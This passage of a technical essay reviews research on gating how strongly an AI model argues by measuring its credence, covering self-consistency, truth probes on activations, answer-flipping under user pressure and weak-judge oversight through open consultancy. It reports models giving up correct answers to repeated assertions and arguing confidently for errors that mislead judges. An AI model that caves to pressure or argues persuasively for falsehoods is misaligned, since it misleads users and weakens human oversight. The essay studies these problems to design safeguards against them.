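A gate that measures credence by agreement among repeated answers gives every self-consistent error a credence of 1, so these errors pass any cut-off. Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a larger model gets 100 wrong, with 60 self-consistent errors each. Even if the gate stops every other error, it stops only 70% of the small model's errors and 40% of the larger one's. Each model still argues for 60 falsehoods, and does so at full effort if it has a licence.

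The problem persists in models newer than Tan and colleagues', which date from 2024. On hard science questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test of Claude models, Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36% against 20%). Some questions have doubtful official answers, which inflates these error rates, but greater self-agreement still doesn't make a model a better candidate for a consistency gate.

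Reasoning reduces a model's mistakes, but it also makes a consistency gate less likely to catch those that remain. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model used reasoning. For the smaller model on hard science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models usually got wrong from 37% to 14%.

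Turning reasoning on can even reverse what a reading means. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the words of the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A developer who changes the reasoning setting therefore has to retest the gate's readings.

### What a dialogue does to confidence

Persuasion takes several turns, during which the user argues back. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested how this affects six models, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social-media posts were hateful. Over four turns, messages written by GPT-4o pressed the model to change its answer. After each turn the researchers asked the original question again, but left this exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence later turns.

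GPT-4o mini was the most resistant, scoring 84% on general knowledge but only 43% on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B scored 4% and under 2%, respectively. None of the six was a leading model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

In a second experiment, the models also had to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 with every answer. In conversations where a model eventually gave way, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell turn by turn before the answer changed. A gate could use this decline as an early warning. But requiring models to state their confidence lowered their resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by about 19 points on average. This is a reason to measure confidence outside the conversation. The researchers suggest that stating a confidence may bring out hidden doubts.

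Newer models can change their answers without any visible loss of confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) gave spatial and physical problems to models that handle images. Repeating the same assertion three times was enough to make a model abandon a correct answer, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition.

The two results are compatible if we track the model's confidence in one fixed claim. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.98, then backs down and answers "no" with a confidence of 0.98. Its reported confidence is unchanged, but its credence in "yes" has fallen from 0.98 to 0.02. A gate that records only the model's confidence in its latest answer will miss the reversal and let the model argue just as strongly for the opposite conclusion.

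Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured how dialogue affects calibration. They asked a model a question, replied to its answer with a persuasive message, and compared its confidence with its accuracy before and after the message. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

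| Reading | First answer | After one persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 19.8 | 28.1 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 |

The damage varied across the three small models and the question sets. Averaged over question sets and methods, the gap grew by about 10 points for the Llama and Qwen models but by only 3 for Gemma 2 9B. On science questions, Llama's self-consistency became slightly better calibrated.

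Zhang and colleagues prevented most of the harm by scoring each new answer against the original question alone, with the dialogue removed. For Llama, this gave a reading based on word probabilities a gap of 7.6 points at the first turn and 8.1 at the second, and the gap never exceeded 9.4 over five turns. With the dialogue included, the gap for the same kind of reading had risen from 6.4 to 26.4.

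Models tend to become more confident as they argue a case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue over policy motions in 60 debates, and after each of three speeches the models privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of debates both sides ended above 75%, although only one could win. Even when models were told their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models were estimating their chance of success rather than their credence in the motion, but a gate that picked up similar optimism would be measuring the effect of the model's own advocacy.

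Confidence also rises when models argue about questions with right answers. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired a Qwen3 model with a DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. When the models disagreed, they exchanged arguments until one changed its answer or both had spoken twice. Models that defended their answers lost no confidence, and models that changed their answers were often more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one.

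Some of that increase was justified, because Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78% to 87%. But in their first answers, the models were generally as confident when wrong as when right. The prompt told them to be confident, which probably exaggerated this. The models were also more likely to yield to a more confident opponent, so their confidence after a discussion partly reflected how assertive the opponent had been.

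This could create a feedback loop in the licence version. If the gate takes a new reading after every reply, a model that becomes more confident by arguing will be allowed to argue harder, even though the user has given it no reason to.

### When to take the reading

The evidence favours reading the model's credence before the argument starts, in a separate conversation that contains the question but not the user's opinion. The developer can word the claim and its denial in several ways in that conversation and average the results. The figure should apply to a fixed claim and be kept out of the conversation with the user.

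If the reading never changed, the model could not respond to good evidence. When a user disputes the model's view of a local parking rule and pastes in the council's new notice, the gate should take a new reading that includes the notice but leaves out the user's insistence. If the user has only repeated the objection, the gate should keep the original reading. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that removing the dialogue would help, but none of these studies tested this way of separating evidence from pressure, and a model would have to decide which parts of a message count as evidence. The gate should also present the evidence in more than one order when it takes the new reading, because order can affect the result.

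Even with a clean reading of the model's credence, taken at the right moment, a gate still lets through errors the model makes every time. To catch those errors, the gate needs information from outside the model's answers.

### What a second model adds

One source is another model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model to read, trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a classifier on the first model's:

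combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score.

Here λ is the weight on the second model, chosen by trial on separate data. In tests on question sets new to the classifiers, adding the second model raised detection of self-consistent errors by about 0.08 on average.

How much a second model helps depends on which model is added. With Qwen2.5 7B as the first model, a classifier on its own activations scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors in science questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score only to between 0.84 and 0.85, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. But Llama's activations alone scored 0.87, so most of the gain came from using more informative activations rather than from combining two models.

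Having models discuss their answers can also help. Vamosi and Forkert found 577 cases in which discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. A filter based on consistency or confidence would have accepted many of those wrong answers.

Other studies found far more overlap than the 9.6% suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 hard science questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those 14. These figures count only questions that the models got wrong together, whereas Tan and colleagues' figure also includes the many that the second model got right. The stronger the second model is compared with the first, the more of those questions it will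 get right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models share more of their errors, so two leading models of similar ability offer less protection.

A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than one good model. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

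A gate should therefore use a second model mainly as a veto. If the second model has low credence in the claim, the first should argue less. If the second model agrees, the first still should not argue harder, because both could have made the same mistake. The veto will sometimes restrain a model that was right, but this does little harm under the limit version. It will also miss many false claims. Even with classifiers that read activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that the second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted.

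## Reading credence from the model's internal activations

Tan and colleagues' best detectors of self-consistent errors use the model's activations instead of its answers. A developer with full access to a model can record its activations while it processes a disputed claim and use them to estimate its credence without asking it how sure it is. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, but not with a commercial model they can reach only through a chat window.

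### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe:

1. Collect statements whose truth is beyond dispute. "The city of Paris is in France" gets the label 1, and a false statement about a city gets the label 0.
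2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer. Poulis and colleagues take them at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, at each of 32 layers.
3. Subtract the average list, *μ*, and fit a list of weights, *w*, so that

   *p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

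   is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Fitting changes only *w* and leaves the language model as it was.
4. To read a new statement, record its activations at the same layer and compute *p*.

Researchers call *w* a truth direction. Each list of activations is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and *w* points from the region of false statements towards the region of true ones. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with *w* = (1.5, 0.5). A statement at (2, −1) after subtraction scores 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which gives *p* = 0.92. If its denial lies at (−1.8, 0.6), it scores −2.4, which gives *p* = 0.08.

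That 0.92 needs to be calibrated before it can be used as a probability. A probe with thousands of weights can separate its training statements almost perfectly, and its outputs then tend to be too extreme on new ones. The developer should therefore score labelled statements that were not used to fit the probe, and count how many are true at each score level. If 170 of 200 such statements with scores between 2 and 3 are true, a score of 2.5 should be treated as a probability of 0.85.

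This conversion depends on how many of the labelled statements are true. Suppose half of them are, but only a fifth of the claims the gate will check are. The odds of truth before any reading are then 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so the developer has to divide the odds by four:

(0.85/0.15) × 1/4 ≈ 1.42, or a probability of 1.42/2.42 ≈ 0.59.

A gate with a cut-off of 0.8 would let the model argue for the claim at the first figure but not at the second. The correction also assumes that the probe's scores are distributed as before among true claims and among false claims.

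Most studies skip the conversion and score a probe only on how well it ranks true statements above false ones. They use the same measure as Tan and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. Good ranking is not enough for a gate, because a probe that gave 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one would get a perfect score.

### Finding a direction without labels

Labelled statements limit a probe to settled facts. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made of a claim and its denial, and looks for a direction that meets two conditions. The two probabilities in a pair, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method minimises the average over all pairs of

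(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The second term penalises a direction that gives 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first condition perfectly. Under the full formula, that direction gets a penalty of 0.25 per pair, compared with 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. More extreme answers always get a smaller penalty, so the method can at best recover which of two statements the model favours, not a credence of 0.6. The penalty also stays the same if true and false change places, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true".

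In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report that the method was fragile in their earlier tests and explain why they expected this. Many properties besides truth rarely hold for both a claim and its denial. For example, if most Westerners believe a claim, they mostly don't believe its denial, so a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe would meet both conditions about as well as one that tracked truth.

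### What would make a reading a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They argue that a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helps. Whether language models do the same is an empirical question. The usual ways of measuring a person's credence, such as offering bets or paying people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, don't help to answer it, because a model can't collect the money and might not care about it.

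Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that meets four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on claims that the model should know about.
- Coherence: they roughly obey the rules of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
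- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works in every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation when it works out what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it reads what the model believes. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of the statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

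Separating truth from the properties that accompany it is much harder than adding negations to the training set. On any list of clear-cut facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that the scientific community accepts. A probe trained on the list could be reading any of these properties, and no test on similar statements would reveal which. Herrmann and Levinstein give examples of claims too unsettled for such a list, including "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" and the broad correctness of Keynesian economics. People argue about claims like these, and a credence gate would have to read the model's credence in them. If the public overrated multivitamins, a probe for common opinion and a probe for truth would give different results on the multivitamin claim, despite having matched on every labelled statement.

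The requirement of use matters more if a gate is meant to keep the model honest than if it is meant only to keep the model from arguing for falsehoods. Activations can contain information that the model never draws on when it writes. A probe that picks up such information may still help to prevent false arguments, but it doesn't show what the model believes in any sense that bears on its honesty. Converting the probe's output to probabilities raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each claim in a group, but only 80% of the claims are true. A well-calibrated probe would report 0.8, which is the better figure for deciding whether the model should argue for a claim, but the model's sincerity depends on its own 95% confidence.

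### Where probes fail to transfer

Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction generalizes from one kind of statement to another. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layer at which a probe began to work well depended on how much the model had to do to check the statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | Where probes work well |
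|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | From the early layers |
| One fact, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | From the early or middle layers |
| Arithmetic | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | Much later |
| Counting | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late |

Poulis and colleagues got these results by training and testing probes on the same kind of statement. They also trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probe was nearly perfect on plain statements, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. This is what would happen if the probe detected whether a city and a country belonged together and ignored the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of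 probe worked on both kinds of statement.

A further measurement supports this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation in activations associated with truth, while a direction that ignores negation accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the direction that ignores negation accounted for more. Earlier studies had usually examined only one layer, so they could reach different conclusions about whether a general truth direction exists.

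Transfer also became much worse when checking a statement took a few more steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction again, and could improve transfer between tasks that depend on recalling facts. Probes therefore work best on simple facts. These results give little reason to trust a probe on whether a higher minimum wage will reduce employment in a particular town, because the answer depends on weighing many facts together.

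Servedio et al. (2025) object that studies of truth in activations have often relied on artificial statements, so their results may not extend to text that a model writes itself. This limitation matters for a gate, which would mostly have to judge the model's own claims.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models' own answers to trivia questions. If each answer is simply labeled right or wrong, a probe can learn, for example, that long answers tend to be wrong. To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was appropriate, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. Correct and wrong answers were each followed by "True" half the time and "False" half the time, so an answer's length does not predict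 the label.

The table compares the two ways of labelling. The researchers trained every probe on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then tested it on new questions from that set and on two other sets, including PopQA, which covers obscure subjects.

| Model | Test questions | Right or wrong labels | "True" or "False" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
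| | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The added word improved transfer in five of six cases, although part of the gain may have come from reading the activations at a different point in the text. All of these scores are too low for a gate to rely on. At 0.65, the probe gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about a third of the time. The models are also very small, so the scores are weak evidence about leading models.

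Bhandari and colleagues' probes were small neural networks, which mostly did better than a single direction. In Gemma, the probes transferred less well to obscure questions when the researchers kept fewer than 256 directions from the activations, and did not transfer at all with 16. "Truth direction" is therefore a simplification, at least in this model. The readings also depended on format. On plain trivia answers with no added word, the same probes still worked in Gemma but were near chance in Llama and no better than chance in Qwen.

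### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

The best evidence for looking inside a model comes from cases where its activations contain a better answer than the one it gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. For any way of scoring answers, they defined a model's knowledge of a fact as

*K* = the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

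In the paper's terms, the model has hidden knowledge if *K* is higher with scores from its activations than with any score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, another model marked them, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on output probabilities. Two used the model's probability of writing the answer, and the third was P(True). None of the people, books or companies in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the test answers during its own training.

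The probe had the highest *K* for every model and every kind of question. On average, it beat the best output-based score by 40%. With a 40% advantage, the probe would rank 70% of the pairs correctly if the output-based score ranked 50% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3 32B, it was 12.5%.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores for six possible answers:

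| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Out of eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the probability of writing the answer ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. If a user said "Volvo" and the model said "BMW", a gate that resampled the model's answers would let the model argue for BMW with a credence of about 0.76, whereas the probe would rank Volvo higher.

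But the example also shows that a probe can rank answers well without its scores being credences. The probe gives the correct answer "Volvo" a probability of 0.08, barely more than it gives "BMW Group". A gate with any reasonable cut-off would stop the model from arguing for either. Using held-out data to convert the scores into credences would help on average, but no conversion can make a narrow gap between scores more informative.

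For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A model that can't produce the right answer can't argue for it unprompted, but a gate could still block the model's own wrong answer when a user suggests the right one. In ordinary question answering, choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7% averaged over the three smaller models.

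### Does the probe read this model's knowledge?

A probe might succeed because some questions are harder than others for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered, and trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then tried to predict each model's success from another model's activations.

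On the full question sets, a model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, only Gemma 2 9B's own activations beat the best alternative, and by just 0.02. This is partly because two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success could usually predict the other's.

The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by 0.015 to 0.034 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. They still had no advantage in mathematics. So a model's activations contain some information about its own knowledge of facts, but most of what a probe reads is available elsewhere. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a larger model's activations revealed a smaller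 model's self-consistent errors slightly better than the smaller model's own did.

These results and Gekhman and colleagues' can both be right, because the probes had different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not help the probe. Ashuach and colleagues compared different questions and gave the probe no answer to judge. A gate has to compare answers when the model and a user disagree, and compare questions when it decides whether the model is sure enough to argue at all. Hidden knowledge helps with comparing answers, but it doesn't show that a probe can set how hard the model argues.

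The claim that the gate makes a model honest depends on the probe reading that model's own beliefs. A probe that works equally well on another model's activations is detecting something about the question, such as how obscure it is, rather than what this model believes about the answer. This may not matter to a developer, as long as the reading is accurate.

### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or false. It distinguishes two kinds of error. A model that has learned little about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, which is close to a guess. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, is drawing on a strong association between Obama and Chicago.

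To sort errors into these groups, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They counted an error as "associated" if this changed the model's output probabilities by more than the average change for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. On 12,293 factual prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

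They then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The first three are probes on different parts of the model's internal state.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the answer position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the answer position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
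| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page-view count in the last row uses nothing from inside the model, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. A probe that scores high on a mixed set of questions may therefore have learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects. The probes also beat page views on associated errors, so the activations contain some information beyond familiarity, but not enough for a gate to depend on.

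Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how far the model relies on the subject, which partly guarantees that associated errors will resemble correct answers. They found the same resemblance when they altered the activations at the name and at the answer position, which played no part in the sorting.

Associated errors are more common on the subjects people are likely to discuss. For the least-viewed subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%, so about three in ten errors were the kind that probes detect poorly. A probe-based gate would therefore restrain the model poorly when it repeated a familiar mistake about a famous person, though it would work well when the model was guessing about an unknown one.

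Training models to decline questions had the same limitation. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions it had answered with unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The study covered short factual completions in two open models. The researchers conclude that detecting errors reliably requires outside help, such as fact-checking or retrieved documents.

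### Readings that flip during a conversation

All of these probes read statements or answers with little or no conversation before them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how probe readings change as a conversation goes on. Its main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they showed the model both possible answers and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a direction to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. Let φ(*q*, *a*) be the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q* before its conversion to a probability. The margin score is

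margin = Σ [φ(*q*, right answer) − φ(*q*, wrong answer)],

added up over the questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, a question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers. After two reversed examples, the margin on general science questions had become negative. This suggested that the direction represented the answer expected in context, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction, including opposite-day versions of the questions in the training set so that it had to classify answers the same way with or without the game. They used this more robust direction in later experiments.

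They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether an AI model is conscious. In the other, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. After each turn, the researchers tested general questions and questions about the conversation's topic. The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin on the topic became negative in both conversations.

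The model's answers changed in the same way. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's reading changed along with the model's answers, although one hope for truth probes was that they would show a stable belief underneath changeable answers. The consciousness result is open to dispute because the researchers counted it as factual for the model to deny having experiences, but the chakra questions had less ambiguous answers. An ordinary check could miss the problem, because the probe still worked normally on general questions, such as basic science, in the middle of either conversation.

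Another experiment most closely resembles the situation a credence gate would face. The researchers replayed a dialogue in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the reading began to swing back and forth depending on which side the model was taking.

Several variations help to explain the effect:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, instead of replaying someone else's text, the result was similar.
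- A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the reading. A story about a model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may simply be worse at taking in a long conversation.
- When a user told the model at the end of the chakra conversation that it was under evaluation, and the model criticised its own earlier replies, the reading moved back towards the facts but the margin stayed below zero. The margin on general questions unexpectedly fell.

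Contrast-consistent search was also unstable. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly when no conversation preceded them. After a long conversation, these runs often did worse than chance even on the general questions, where the labelled method had remained accurate.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results as role-play, in which the model's representations shift to fit the part it is playing but its underlying knowledge or "beliefs" don't fundamentally change. The swings during the argument support this, since neither side gave evidence that would justify reversing one's opinion at every turn. The weak effect of stories also supports it, since the model takes no part in them. But the study covered only a few conversations, and it did not establish what causes the changes or whether the model uses the representations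 the probe reads. Asking the test question might itself have changed the model's role.

Deliberately changing the activations also had unpredictable effects. Pushing them along a related direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. A developer therefore can't assume that an adjustment tested on isolated questions will work the same way during an argument.

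### When to read the activations

Suppose a user practising for a debate asks the model to defend homeopathy, and after ten turns asks whether to use it for a child's asthma. Because the model has been playing an advocate, its activations at that point may represent homeopathy as effective. If the gate reads them, the licence version would then let the model argue harder for homeopathy, which could strengthen the role that produced the reading.

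Reading the claim in a fresh context avoids this, but misses whatever the model has learned since the conversation began, such as an online notice that a manufacturer has recalled an inhaler. So, as with stated confidence, the gate has to add the new evidence to the fresh context and leave out the argument. Lampinen and colleagues' stories give some support for this, because the reading moved much less when the model was only shown text than when it took part in a conversation. But the stories were obviously fiction, and the researchers didn't test whether a false document that looked genuine would have moved the reading more.

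A gate could also take a second reading inside the conversation and compare the two. If they differ and no new evidence has appeared, the model's role probably explains the difference, and the gate should use the fresh reading. If new evidence has appeared, the developer can't tell from the readings alone how much of the difference comes from the evidence and how much from the role. The limit version can then use the lower reading, though this will sometimes hold back a model that has learned something true.

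A fresh context also lets a developer present each claim in the same format as the labelled statements used to calibrate the probe. The probe's scores are most reliable when the formats match, because negation, layer, instructions and even one added word can all change them. A check inside the user's conversation can't always match, since no set of labelled statements can cover every conversation that users will have.

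## What happens when the model is sincerely wrong

A credence gate lets a model argue for any error it holds with enough confidence. The harm depends on how often listeners notice the error. The closest existing test is the open consultancy. In this experiment, a model picks an answer to a question and argues for it, with no opponent, to a judge who usually knows less. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then decides which answer is right. In an ordinary consultancy, the researchers choose which answer the model defends, and usually assign it the wrong one half the time.

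Fabien Roger proposed the method in *Open consultancy* (2024) as a way to get useful answers from AI systems that know more than people and may be scheming against them. Roger's version also trains the model to be as convincing as possible. The experiments described here left out that training, so they may understate how convincing a wrong answer can be.

If a question has two possible answers, an open consultancy works like a credence gate with a cut-off of 0.5, because the model argues at full effort for whichever answer it finds more probable. A higher cut-off would stop some of the errors that got through in these experiments, but the results don't show how many, because none of the studies measured the consultant's credence.

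### How judges treat a wrong answer

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to two possible answers. The consultant argued for up to three rounds, using about 150 words each time, and the judge could ask it questions.

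| Type of question | What the judge could see | How often the consultant picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article | Only the passages the consultant quoted | 88% |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Everything the consultant saw | 84% |
| Questions about images | Everything the consultant saw | 71% |

Judges usually accepted the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues report that judges found the consultant equally convincing in both cases.

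A judge like this can be less accurate than someone who simply accepts whatever the model says. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of questions, and the judge accepts a share *s* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. Then

judge's accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*r*.

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *a*, so the judge improves on that only if

(1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·(1 − *s*).

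If the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who rejects 5% of its right answers loses 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. To make up for this, the judge has to catch more than a quarter of the model's errors.

### Why self-chosen errors mislead more

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with ordinary consultancy. When the consultant defended a right answer, judges did about equally well whether or not that answer was the model's own. When it defended a wrong answer, judges did worse if the answer was the model's own.

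For this comparison, the researchers reused existing transcripts of the consultant defending each answer to each question. They asked the model the same questions directly, then kept the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave. The consultant had the same instructions throughout and never chose a side, so the difference must come from the questions themselves or from how the model argues for an answer it would have given anyway.

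Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the questions. A model makes its own mistakes mostly on hard questions, whereas the researchers assigned wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. A weaker judge probably finds the same questions hard. People chose the questions in one set because they lead language models into common misconceptions, and a judge trained on similar text may share those misconceptions.

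A sincerely mistaken model may also argue better than one defending an answer it considers false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models win more often when they defend what they believe. Kenton and colleagues add that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have hampered them when they had to defend an answer they considered false. That training would not hamper a model that believes its wrong answer.

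The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If difficulty is responsible, a developer could set a stricter cut-off for the gate on hard subjects. But if sincerity improves the arguments, the errors that pass the gate are the ones the model defends best. In either case, experiments that assign the model a wrong answer probably understate how much sincere errors mislead people.

### People and a model that is usually right

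The judges in that test were all language models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with human participants, who knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

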